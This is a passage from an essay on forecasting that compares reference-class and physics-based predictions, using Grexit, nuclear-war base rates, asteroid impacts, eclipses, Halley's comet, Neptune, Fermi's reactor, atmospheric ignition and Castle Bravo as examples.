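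Sometimes it is easy to choose which group of past cases to use. A hydroelectric dam is both a dam and a power plant. On a $1 billion estimate, Flyvbjerg's average cost overruns would add $960 million if it is classed as a dam and $360 million if it is classed as a power plant. The higher figure is the better guide because much of the risk comes from the river and the rock, as it does for other dams but not for a gas-fired plant.

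In 2015 Greece seemed close to leaving the euro, which no country had ever done. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Tetlock points out that "Grexit" could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. He thinks such classes of past events are useful even for events that look unique. But negotiations fail far more often than countries withdraw from agreements, and it isn't obvious which class fit Greece better. Greece kept the euro, but that one outcome can't show which class was right.

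Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish estimating one individual probability from making many predictions at once. A transport ministry with hundreds of projects can check whether its reference classes predict the right overruns on average and redraw them if they don't, but nobody could do this for a single event such as Grexit.

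Without such a check, arguments tend to turn into what Stuart Armstrong (2017) calls reference class tennis in *The Outside View isn't magic*. One side offers a past case as a precedent, the other denies that it belongs in the class, and each prefers the cases that favour its own conclusion. (He is not the Armstrong who tested extrapolation methods.) He suggests finding a model that explains the cases. Under Goodhart's law, for example, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If a government pays factory managers by the number of shoes they produce, it can expect a great many bad shoes. To judge whether the same will happen when a central bank targets national output, we need to know what caused the past failures, not just have a list of them. The factory managers were paid by the target measure, but a shoe manufacturer has no reason to falsify its sales when they are such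 a tiny part of national output.

Armstrong's remedy needs a good model, but people often turn to reference classes because they don't have one. When there is no good model, he asks whether a single explanation could plausibly connect the cases. He doubts that one could for grand trends that join the evolution of the human brain to the farming and industrial revolutions, since each has its own local causes. A commenter disagreed, suggesting that changes in how innovations spread might link several of them. They were still arguing about classes, but they now disagreed about causes, which historical evidence can help to settle.

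### Eighty years without nuclear war

A forecaster who distrusts all the available classes can still use the event's own record, even if it consists entirely of zeros. Suppose that an event has the same probability p in every year and that the years are independent. The chance of n years without it is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

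(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an event has not happened in n years, and its probability is the same each year and independent of other years, the 95% upper confidence limit on that yearly probability is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and 80 years without such use gives an upper limit of about 3.7% a year.

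The rule of three gives a ceiling and no best guess. For a best guess, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that before any evidence every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n trials without the event, the average of the values, weighted by how well each fits the record, is

1/(n + 2)

For 80 years this comes to 1/82, or 1.2% a year.

These figures imply very different chances of nuclear war over the next 80 years. A constant risk of 3.7% a year gives a 95% chance. Laplace's rule gives about 50%, because its yearly estimate falls with each further year of peace. A risk of 0.01% a year, which fits the record better than either, gives less than 1%.

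Laplace's starting assumption strongly affects the result. With no record, his rule puts the chance of nuclear war in the first year at one half. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and near 1, and it cuts the estimate after 80 years from 1.2% to 0.6%. Laplace's rule also uses no information about nuclear weapons, so it gives the same 1.2% for any event that has not happened in 80 years, such as an alien landing.

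The assumption of a constant risk is also doubtful, since the danger was surely greater during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in most other years. If the risk varied but the years were still independent, the 3.7% limit applies to the average risk over the past 80 years, not to next year's risk, when there may be more nuclear powers or fewer treaties. The years may also not be independent. If one lasting condition, such as a stable balance between two superpowers, kept the peace for decades, those decades are closer to a single observation than to dozens, and they help little in judging what happens once the condition ends.

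Human extinction raises a further difficulty, because nobody would survive to record it. A species' chance of surviving ten centuries is 35% if its extinction risk is 10% a century and 99% if the risk is 0.1%. A distant observer who had picked out the species in advance would therefore take its survival as evidence of the lower risk. But the survivors would find no extinction in their records at either level of risk. People disagree about how far survivors can treat their own survival as evidence, so it is unsafe to apply the rule of three to the roughly 300,000 years of human existence and conclude that the risk is at most 1 in 100,000 a year. The problem is smaller for nuclear war, which would probably leave people alive to record it.

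### Asteroids

No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, yet astronomers can estimate the risk of one with some confidence because small impacts are common. Narayanan and Kapoor, who treat asteroids as an exception among threats to human survival, note that people have observed thousands of these impacts. An object about 20 metres across, like the one that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, reaches Earth roughly once every 80 years.

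Asteroid impacts become rarer with size in a fairly regular way. Among small objects, a tenfold increase in diameter makes impacts about 500 times rarer. Physics gives a reason to expect roughly this pattern, since asteroids collide and break into a few large pieces and many small ones. A simple theory of repeated breakage predicts a factor of about 300. So the same process produces both the small impacts people have seen and the large ones they haven't. Nobody has a comparable reason to estimate the frequency of nuclear war from that of border skirmishes.

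An asteroid one kilometre across is 50 times as wide as the Chelyabinsk object. If the relation between size and frequency for small objects held at this size, such an impact would be about 40,000 times rarer, happening once in some three million years. Astronomers can check this figure by counting the asteroids themselves. About 900 asteroids at least that wide have orbits that come near the Earth's, and each has around a two in a billion chance of hitting the Earth in a given year. Together they should produce an impact about once in 550,000 years. The extrapolated rate was too low by a factor of six, probably because gravity holds large asteroids together, making them harder to break than small ones. Craters on the Moon provide another check, and they avoid the problem of survivors' records because they remain whatever happens to life on Earth.

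Forecasters also need physics to work out what size of asteroid would be catastrophic. A rocky asteroid one kilometre across, travelling at 20 kilometres a second, carries the energy of about 75,000 megatons of TNT. The main danger to people far from the impact is dust and soot that would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Researchers usually put the threshold for a global catastrophe at one or two kilometres. This is less certain than the impact rate because it depends on the atmosphere and on how well societies could cope with a lost harvest. Killing all of humanity would probably take a much larger object. The one that struck 66 million years ago, when the dinosaurs died out, was about ten kilometres across.

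By November 2025 astronomers had found more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre across, and none of these is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. At the long-run rate, the chance of an impact by an asteroid that large is about 1 in 5,500 per century. If only the undiscovered 5% still pose a threat, the chance falls to about 1 in 110,000 for the coming century. No record of past impacts could have justified this lower estimate, which depends on calculating the path of each known asteroid.

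## What do predictions in astronomy show about patterns and laws?

Astronomers use Newton's law of gravity, with small corrections, to predict an asteroid's path a century ahead. Earlier astronomers forecast events in the sky for about two thousand years without this law, by extending patterns in old records. Both kinds of forecast were specific enough that researchers can still measure their errors.

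### Eclipses without a theory

Babylonian astronomers recorded eclipses on clay tablets during the last seven centuries BC. They noticed that an eclipse is often followed by a similar one 6,585 days later, a little over 18 years. The English astronomer Edmond Halley later revived this cycle and called it the Saros. The Babylonians had no correct theory of why it worked. *How the Ancient Art of Eclipse Prediction Became an Exact Science* (Quanta Magazine, 2024) gives the modern explanation, which is that three cycles of the Moon line up again after that time.

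| Cycle of the Moon | Days | Cycles in a Saros | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New moon to new moon | 29.5306 | 223 | 6,585.32 |
| Crossing the plane of the Earth's orbit, in the same direction | 27.2122 | 242 | 6,585.35 |
| Closest approach to the Earth | 27.5546 | 239 | 6,585.55 |

A solar eclipse happens when the Moon is new as it crosses the plane of Earth's orbit, which puts the Sun, Moon and Earth in line. If this happens today, it will happen again one Saros (about 18 years) later. The Moon's distance from Earth also nearly repeats over a Saros, so the Moon looks about the same size each time.

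*Babylonian Predictions of Lunar and Solar Eclipse Times* (1996) compared forecasts on Babylonian tablets with modern calculations. All 61 solar forecasts matched an eclipse visible somewhere on Earth, with a typical timing error of just under two hours. Of the 40 lunar forecasts, just over half matched eclipses in which the Moon entered the Earth's dark inner shadow, with a typical error of just over an hour, and most of the others matched fainter eclipses. The forecasts did not become more accurate over the period, despite centuries of further records.

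The cycle is much less useful for predicting where a solar eclipse will be visible. A Saros lasts about a third of a day more than a whole number of days, so the next eclipse falls about a third of the way round the world. Many of the Babylonians' 61 eclipses took place far from Babylon. Herodotus credited the Greek philosopher Thales with predicting an eclipse, usually dated to 585 BC, and some historians have suggested that Thales used a cycle. *On the Eclipse of Thales, Cycles and Probabilities* (2013) rejects two such proposals, partly because the cycles miss other eclipses that would have been just as visible. For the eclipse of 1715, Halley combined old methods with Newton's theory and published a map of the Moon's shadow crossing England, which placed the shadow's northern edge about 20 miles off.

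The Moon's motions also show when the pattern will end. In the table, 223 lunar months fall short of 242 crossings by less than an hour. The Moon's position relative to the crossing point therefore shifts slightly in the same direction with each eclipse in a series, and after roughly 1,200 to 1,550 years its shadow misses the Earth. Someone who knew only the dates of past eclipses in the series would have no reason to expect it to stop.

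The Saros worked so well because the Moon's motions hardly change over centuries, a regularity that also makes tide tables possible. The Moon doesn't react to forecasts either, unlike the sellers in Lucas's model.

### A rule for the distances of the planets

Johann Titius, a German astronomer, noticed a pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun, and his colleague Johann Bode popularised it from 1772. *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016) gives the Titius–Bode rule as

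a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^n

where a is the distance in astronomical units (AU), the average distance from the Earth to the Sun. Venus has n = 0, the Earth has n = 1, and n rises by one for each step outwards. The rule fitted the six planets then known if astronomers left a gap at n = 3, between Mars and Jupiter. They later found three bodies that put it to the test.

| Body | Found | n | Rule (AU) | Actual (AU) | Error |
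|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus | 1781 | 6 | 0.4 + 0.3 × 64 = 19.6 | 19.2 | +2% |
| Ceres | 1801 | 3 | 0.4 + 0.3 × 8 = 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| Neptune | 1846 | 7 | 0.4 + 0.3 × 128 = 38.8 | 30.1 | +29% |

The Titius–Bode rule gives a planet's distance from the Sun as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ AU. Uranus and Ceres were discovered after the rule was proposed, and both fit it closely. After these discoveries, according to *John Couch Adams* (2020), the rule rose from a curiosity to a "law". But it had always needed an exception for Mercury. Venus has n = 0, so the next planet inwards should have n = −1, which puts Mercury at 0.55 AU when it is really at 0.39. To get close, astronomers had to set n to minus infinity, which removes the second term and leaves 0.4 AU.

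Like Titius and Bode, the Babylonians had no correct theory, but they had centuries of eclipses to learn from and were predicting more events of the same kind. Titius and Bode knew the distances of only six planets, and applying their rule to Uranus or Neptune meant extending it beyond the most distant of those six. The rule fit Uranus but not Neptune. Nobody knew of a cause that would make the distance from the Sun nearly double from one planet to the next, so nobody could say how far out the doubling should continue.

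### The return of Halley's comet

Halley used Newton's methods to calculate the orbits of 24 comets seen between 1337 and 1698. The comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed nearly the same path, and in 1705 he announced that they were one comet, which would return in 1758. He needed the theory of orbits to find this pattern. History Today's *Calculating the Return of Halley’s Comet* stresses that he did not simply spot a regular interval in a list of dates.

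The intervals were uneven. Rigaud's *Some account of Halley's Astronomiae Cometicae Synopsis* lists the dates Halley calculated for the comet's closest approaches to the Sun: 25 August 1531, 16 October 1607 and 4 September 1682, in the old calendar. The first interval was 27,811 days and the second 27,352, a difference of 15 months. Projecting these intervals forward from 1682 gives the first three forecasts below, converted to the modern calendar. The comet actually passed closest to the Sun on 13 March 1759.

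| Method | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest gap | 4 August 1757 | 586 days early |
| Repeat the average gap | 22 March 1758 | 356 days early |
| Repeat the longer gap | 6 November 1758 | 127 days early |
| Calculate the pull of Jupiter and Saturn | 15 April 1759 | 33 days late |

The new gap was 27,938 days, longer than both earlier ones, so any average of the two would have given too early a date.

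Halley worked out that the comet would be late. In the summer of 1681, on its way towards the Sun, it had spent several months near Jupiter, whose gravity first sped it up and later slowed it down. Halley reasoned that the speeding up had lasted longer, so the comet left slightly faster and on a longer orbit. He calculated that a speed increase of only one part in 120 would have sent it away for good. He did not calculate how late the comet would be, but knowing that it would be late led him to revise his forecast to the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759, which was closer to the actual return than any projection from past gaps.

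The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut calculated the delay with the help of the astronomers Joseph Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute. Marsden, in *Comet Halley and History*, describes them working from morning till night for six months, calculating the pull of Jupiter and Saturn on the comet step by step. Clairaut announced the result in November 1758, before anyone had seen the comet return. He warned that the small quantities he had left out could shift the date by a month, and his error was slightly more than that. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Clairaut, Alexis-Claude* (2008), he later refined the calculation to 4 April and then to 31 March. Those dates are weaker evidence for his method because he already knew the actual date.

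The best forecasts for the next two returns of Halley's comet, in 1835 and 1910, were only three or four days early. In 1967 H. F. Michielsen rechecked earlier calculations by computer and found that they needed a correction of about four days at every return. Such a steady error suggested a missing cause, as it did with the coffee that always stayed warmer than Newton's law of cooling predicted. The cause was probably gas escaping from the comet and pushing it slightly off course. With that force included, astronomers in the 1970s correctly predicted that the comet would pass closest to the Sun on 9 February 1986.

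Halley had also suggested two other returning comets. He thought the comets of 1532 and 1661 might be the same, which would have brought it back around 1790. Astronomers published tables for that return, but no comet came. Halley had admitted that the observations from 1532 were too rough to settle the matter, and he left the match out of his later edition. He also matched the comet of 1680 with one seen in 1106 and with earlier ones, at intervals of about 575 years. Marsden reports that this match was wrong too. Halley's list of calculated orbits went back only to 1337, so for the older comets he had to rely on the spacing of the dates and similar descriptions.

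### Finding Neptune

By the 1840s Uranus had drifted from its calculated path. *Towards Strong AI* (2024), which uses the episode as an example of scientific reasoning, lists three explanations available at the time: Newton's law might not hold so far from the Sun, the observations might be wrong, or an unseen body might be pulling on the planet. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England independently pursued the third explanation.

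Le Verrier and Adams had to work backwards from the disturbance in Uranus's orbit to its cause, and several causes could produce much the same disturbance. A heavy planet far away can pull on Uranus about as hard as a lighter one nearby. Both men started with a distance from the Titius–Bode rule. According to *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017), Le Verrier first assumed that the planet was twice as far from the Sun as Uranus. Both later reduced the distance, but not by enough, as the figures in *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) show.

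| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun (AU) | 36 | 37 | 30 |
| Mass (Earth = 1) | 36 | 50 | 17 |
| Pull on Uranus when nearest (Neptune = 1) | 0.88 | 1.08 | 1 |

The last row is a rough calculation from the other two, dividing each planet's mass by the square of its distance from Uranus. The predicted planets were two to three times too heavy but also too far away, so the two errors nearly cancelled.

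Le Verrier sent his predicted position for Neptune to the Berlin Observatory. Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found the planet on 23 September 1846, the evening his letter arrived. *Game of Orbits* (2018) puts the error in his prediction at about 52 arcminutes, just under one degree. Adams published his orbit only after the discovery.

When astronomers worked out Neptune's real orbit, the American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a "happy accident". He had a point about the orbit, because Le Verrier's predicted planet, at 36 AU, would take about 216 years to go round the Sun, compared with 165 for Neptune, and the two would have drifted far apart over the following decades. But Le Verrier had good evidence for the direction in which he asked Galle to look. Neptune had passed closest to Uranus in the early 1820s, and the disturbances in Uranus's motion around that time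 indicated where the pull was coming from. Le Verrier was right that an unseen planet was causing them, and he predicted its direction well even though two of his main parameters were badly wrong.

### Vulcan, the planet that wasn't there

Le Verrier next found a discrepancy in Mercury's motion. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun slowly moves round the Sun, and the other known planets account for most of this movement. Later measurements put the unexplained part at 43 arcseconds a century. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so at that rate a full turn would take three million years.

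In 1859 Le Verrier proposed the same kind of explanation that had worked for Uranus, an unseen planet or a group of asteroids, this time inside Mercury's orbit. Edmond Lescarbault, a French doctor and amateur astronomer, reported seeing a small object cross the Sun. Le Verrier visited him, accepted the report, and announced the discovery of a planet he named Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, including during solar eclipses, when the Moon hides the Sun's glare. Several claimed to have seen it, but nobody could confirm that it existed.

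Le Verrier had good reasons to trust Newton's law. A century earlier, Clairaut and two other leading mathematicians had used it to calculate the movement of the Moon's orbit and got only half the observed value. Clairaut proposed adding a term to the law. By the end of 1748 he had found that the error came from the mathematical approximations, and he withdrew the proposal the next year. The discovery of Neptune was a second case in which an apparent failure of the law turned out to have another cause.

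But two cases made a small reference class, and neither involved conditions like Mercury's. Mercury is the closest planet to the Sun, where the Sun's gravity is strongest and planets move fastest. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, accounts for the missing movement without another planet. On each orbit, the closest point advances by an extra angle, in radians, of

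6πGM ÷ (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the planet's average distance from the Sun and e a measure of how stretched its orbit is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. Einstein did not adjust any number in the theory to fit Mercury.

The success with Neptune misled other astronomers too. In the early twentieth century, the American astronomer Percival Lowell attributed apparent remaining irregularities in Uranus's orbit to another unseen planet. Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto in 1930 while searching for that planet. After the discovery of Pluto's moon Charon in 1978, astronomers could estimate Pluto's mass, which was far too small to have caused the irregularities, so finding Pluto was more of an accident than finding Neptune.

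A discrepancy alone didn't show astronomers what was wrong. The Moon's discrepancy came from an error in the calculation, Uranus's from a missing input, and Mercury's from Newton's law itself. Nineteenth-century astronomers could not have found the flaw in Newton's law by studying Uranus more carefully, because Einstein's formula gives that planet an extra movement of about 0.002 arcseconds a century, some 18,000 times smaller than Mercury's and far too small for them to measure.

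## What does the nuclear chain reaction show about thresholds?

The error in Newton's law grows gradually the closer a planet is to the Sun, but a nuclear chain reaction changes abruptly at its threshold. Physicists worked out what would happen before anyone had seen a chain reaction, so it is a good test of forecasting abrupt changes.

### Moonshine

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association that experiments had proved hopes of releasing the atom's energy to be "moonshine", according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933).

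Rutherford had good evidence for his remark. In the latest experiments, physicists fired a beam of protons at a target. Nuclei repel protons because both carry a positive charge, and most of the beam lost its energy without splitting anything. The few hits released far less energy than the beam consumed. A stronger beam would have produced more hits but also used more energy, so there would have been a net loss at any scale. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) defends Rutherford's remark on these grounds and compares a power source of this kind to an engine running on antimatter from a particle accelerator.

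Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, later recalled that he was thinking about Rutherford's remark that autumn when he thought of a process that needed no beam. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If a nucleus absorbed one neutron and released two, those two could split two more nuclei, and after ten steps there would be about a thousand neutrons.

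Szilard did not know of any element that behaved this way. On the blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein finds mostly unworkable schemes in the patent Szilard filed in 1934. One relied on pairs of neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed. In another, a neutron knocked a second neutron out of beryllium, but that reaction uses energy instead of releasing it. Physicists did not yet know atomic weights accurately, and a colleague recalls in an interview for Web of Stories that Szilard thought beryllium's last neutron was not bound at all. An early draft mentioned uranium and thorium, but Szilard removed that passage.

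In late 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that neutrons can split uranium atoms, a process called fission. Szilard had already worked out that a chain reaction would follow if the splitting released enough neutrons. Others were slower to take the idea seriously. The physicist Enrico Fermi once put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 percent, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of AI.

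Wellerstein thinks a physicist in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed Szilard's patent. A commenter on the post objects that Rutherford had suggested in 1920 that neutrons might stick together, so the idea was not eccentric. Szilard's forecast was only conditional. If a suitable element existed, a large enough lump of it would sustain a chain reaction, but he could not tell from his theory whether one existed. Rutherford was right about proton beams, but their failure was weak evidence about a process that produces more of the particles that drive it.

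### The multiplication factor

A chain reaction's multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. A uranium nucleus releases two or three neutrons when it splits, but k is much lower because some neutrons escape and others enter nuclei without splitting them.

Uranium emits a few neutrons without any help. When k is below 1, each of these starts a chain that dies out, and the average number of neutrons in the chain, counting the first, is

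1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

A steady source therefore produces a steady count, amplified by this factor. The last column below gives the amplification if the true k is 0.0005 higher.

| k | Amplification | If k is 0.0005 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.002 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 105 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

When k is above 1, each generation of neutrons is larger than the last, and the number of neutrons grows until something stops it. Yet as k passes 1, individual neutrons behave almost exactly as they do at 0.999.

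A forecaster needs only a rough value of k when it is far from the threshold, but near the threshold an error of one part in two thousand can double the predicted neutron count or make the difference between predicting a steady count and a runaway one.

### Chicago Pile-1

In late 1942 Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, on a squash court at the University of Chicago. They stacked graphite bricks in layers, with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide set into them. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, rose as the pile grew.

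The team needed to know when k would reach 1, to avoid crossing the threshold by accident. Each night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) lists the results. A is the foil's activity in counts per minute, and R is the effective radius of the pile in centimetres.

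| Layers | A | R² ÷ A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | no limit | – |

Suppose a forecaster at layer 36 had extrapolated the activity itself from the readings at layers 25 and 36. A straight line gives about 1,000 at layer 54, and growth by a constant percentage gives about 3,100. The actual figure was 12,400. Neither curve includes a threshold, so neither would have shown that the pile would cross a threshold three layers after layer 54.

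Fermi extrapolated from the last column. According to the theory of neutrons in a pile, if the materials were just good enough to reach k = 1 at infinite size, A would grow in proportion to R², and R² ÷ A would stay constant. With better materials, the ratio falls as the pile grows and reaches zero at the size where k equals 1 and A has no limit. A forecaster can therefore find that size by extending a falling line to zero, which is much easier than predicting A as it grows towards infinity.

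A straight line through the ratios at layers 25 and 36 reaches zero at about layer 50. This is six layers too early, probably because the last layers were smaller than in the original plan for a sphere and the best materials were near the centre. The error was in the safe direction. Using layers 45 and 51 gives layer 54. Using layers 51 and 54 gives layer 56, which matches Fermi's figure, and the team stopped at layer 57.

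Fermi extrapolated just as much as someone extending the counts would have, but he knew from the theory which quantity to extend and what it would mean when that quantity reached zero.

The team had also estimated the critical size in advance from smaller test piles that could not sustain a reaction. Fermi's figures from those tests imply a critical effective radius of about 367 centimetres for the finished pile's mix of materials, and the pile measured about 355. The plans allowed for much larger errors. According to Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the project, the pile reached the threshold at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The builders had also enclosed it in a tent of balloon cloth so that they could pump out the air if k was slightly too low.

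On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team pulled out the last strip of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, in small steps. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. In mid-afternoon Fermi asked for the strip to be pulled out another foot. According to Atomic Archive's *Time Out for Lunch*, he told Arthur Compton, who ran the laboratory, that this time the trace on the recorder would climb without levelling off. He was right, though anyone judging by the earlier steps that day would have expected it to level off again.

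### Why the pile grew slowly

With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled roughly once a minute. At 0.06% growth per generation, doubling takes about 1,155 generations. A typical neutron in a graphite pile lasts about a thousandth of a second. If every neutron lasted only that long, the count would double in little more than a second.

It took a minute because the fragments of split nuclei release some neutrons late, many of them after several seconds. These delayed neutrons make up only about 0.65% of the total, but without them the multiplication factor k would fall from 1.0006 to about 0.994 and the reaction couldn't grow. It can therefore grow only as the delayed neutrons arrive.

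A second threshold lies near k = 1.0065, above which the reaction can grow without delayed neutrons. At k = 1.01 the number of neutrons would double about five times a second, far too fast for a person to control by moving cadmium strips by hand.

Smyth reports that physicists had measured the delayed neutrons by May 1942. Fermi's team therefore had good reason to expect a slow rise just above the first threshold. They couldn't have learned this from the foil readings, which showed the steady count at each size but not how fast the count would grow once k passed 1.

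### Setting fire to the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If the energy released by fusion made more nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Nobody had yet exploded an atomic bomb, so there were no past cases to count. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low. The first test went ahead in July 1945.

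Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a full argument in a secret report the following year. Like the pile, the atmosphere has a threshold. A nuclear fire in air can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the air loses it. The main loss comes from hot electrons, which give off X-rays that escape through the surrounding air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller divided the rate of loss by the rate of production and called the result the safety factor, which must fall below 1 for the fire to spread.

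Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" uses a deliberately high figure, as if nuclei reacted whenever they touched. It also assumes that every reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that the likely reactions could give. Even so, energy losses exceed energy production at every temperature. The margin becomes thin only towards 100 billion degrees, whereas Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature a bomb produces in air at a few million.

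Later work supported the conclusion. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei and found it less likely than the report had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. Wellerstein writes on Restricted Data that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) that they contain.

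The 1946 report ends with caveats to its main result, stating that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that the reaction might conceivably spread in some more complicated way. In October 1945, Teller had told Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the calculations then extrapolated further from known facts.

Compton reportedly said years later that he would have stopped the bomb test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. The doubt is justified, because comparing energy gains with losses can rule out ignition if the physics is complete, but it doesn't give the probability of a mistake or omission.

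### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb design, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15.

Bravo used a new fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium when it absorbs a neutron, and tritium fuses easily with deuterium. The rest was mostly lithium-7. In the usual account, which Restricted Data also gives, the designers assumed that lithium-7 would not react. But a fast enough neutron can split lithium-7, which also produces tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a discussion of lawsuits against particle accelerators, uses Bravo as an example of an incomplete model.

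That account may be wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024) state in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that the often-repeated story about lithium-7 is false. They also co-wrote a paper on "the Puzzle of the Castle Bravo Prediction", which appears in a list published by Los Alamos National Laboratory. Much about the design remains secret, so outsiders can't easily check what went wrong. Bravo is still a clear example of a mechanistic forecast that failed, but it may not show that the designers overlooked a reaction.

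The new fuel probably contributed to the error. *Castle Bravo*, an official history of the test (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), reports that in 1952 Los Alamos expected about 10 megatons from an earlier device, Ivy Mike, with an outside possibility of 50. Mike, which used liquid deuterium instead, produced 10.4 megatons. The largest explosion before the Ivy tests had been 0.225 megatons, so no trend in past yields would have given that forecast. The next test after Bravo, Castle Romeo, also used lithium fuel and yielded 11 megatons, which *The Black Hole Case* describes as triple the prediction. Two large errors in the same direction suggest that the designers had misjudged something common to both devices.

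The designers had not ruled out 15 megatons, however. Kunkle and Ristvet found that the scientists running the test had asked for an upper limit as well as a most probable yield, and that the actual yield was within the upper limit. The safety rules used the upper limit for people and the most probable yield for equipment. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, chose distances for the aircraft by assuming that the yield might exceed 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this caution may have saved lives.

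Fallout still reached inhabited atolls, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this would have happened even at the expected yield. A mushroom cloud's size depends only weakly on the yield, and the cloud from a later 7-megaton test was not much smaller. If they are right, a perfect forecast of the yield would not have prevented the contamination unless the planners had also forecast the fallout correctly.

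### An upper limit and a best estimate

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to show that energy production stayed below energy loss. When they didn't know a number, they could use the most dangerous plausible value, and any error would probably mean the true margin was wider than they calculated. Bravo's designers couldn't do this when they calculated its most probable yield, because they needed every important number to be about right. Errors could also multiply, since each reaction in the device supplied heat or neutrons for others.

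The same designers also calculated an upper limit for Bravo, and it held, so a cautious limit can be sound even when the best estimate is poor. It is therefore hard to blame the poor estimate simply on the lack of a precedent, since nobody had ignited the atmosphere either.

Such a limit protects against wrong values for the processes in the calculation, but not necessarily against an omitted process. The ignition report left out a reaction that Wiescher and Langanke point out, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. Nuclear tests had roughly doubled the amount of this carbon in the atmosphere by the 1960s. The omission did not affect the conclusion about ignition, because the reaction uses up a neutron without releasing another and so can't sustain a chain.

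## Did climate physics predict warming better than a forecast of no change?

The designers of Castle Bravo could check their forecast against only one explosion. Climate scientists have published forecasts of global warming, calculated from physics, since 1970, and thermometers have recorded what followed, so anyone can score these forecasts the same way as those for the cup of coffee. In 2009 three researchers did so and concluded that policymakers would lose little by assuming that the temperature would not change.

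### The greenhouse calculation

The Sun heats the Earth, which loses this heat by sending infrared radiation to space. Carbon dioxide (CO2) absorbs some of that radiation. With more CO2, the radiation that escapes comes from higher, colder air, which gives off less. The planet then takes in more energy than it loses and warms until the two balance again.

Climate scientists call the initial imbalance a forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. For CO2, the IPCC's *The Scientific Basis* (2001) gives the formula

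forcing = 5.35 × ln(C ÷ C₀)

where C₀ is the old concentration and C the new one. (The IPCC, or Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, is the UN body that assesses climate research.) Doubling CO2 gives 5.35 × 0.693, or 3.7 watts per square metre, and doubling it again adds another 3.7.

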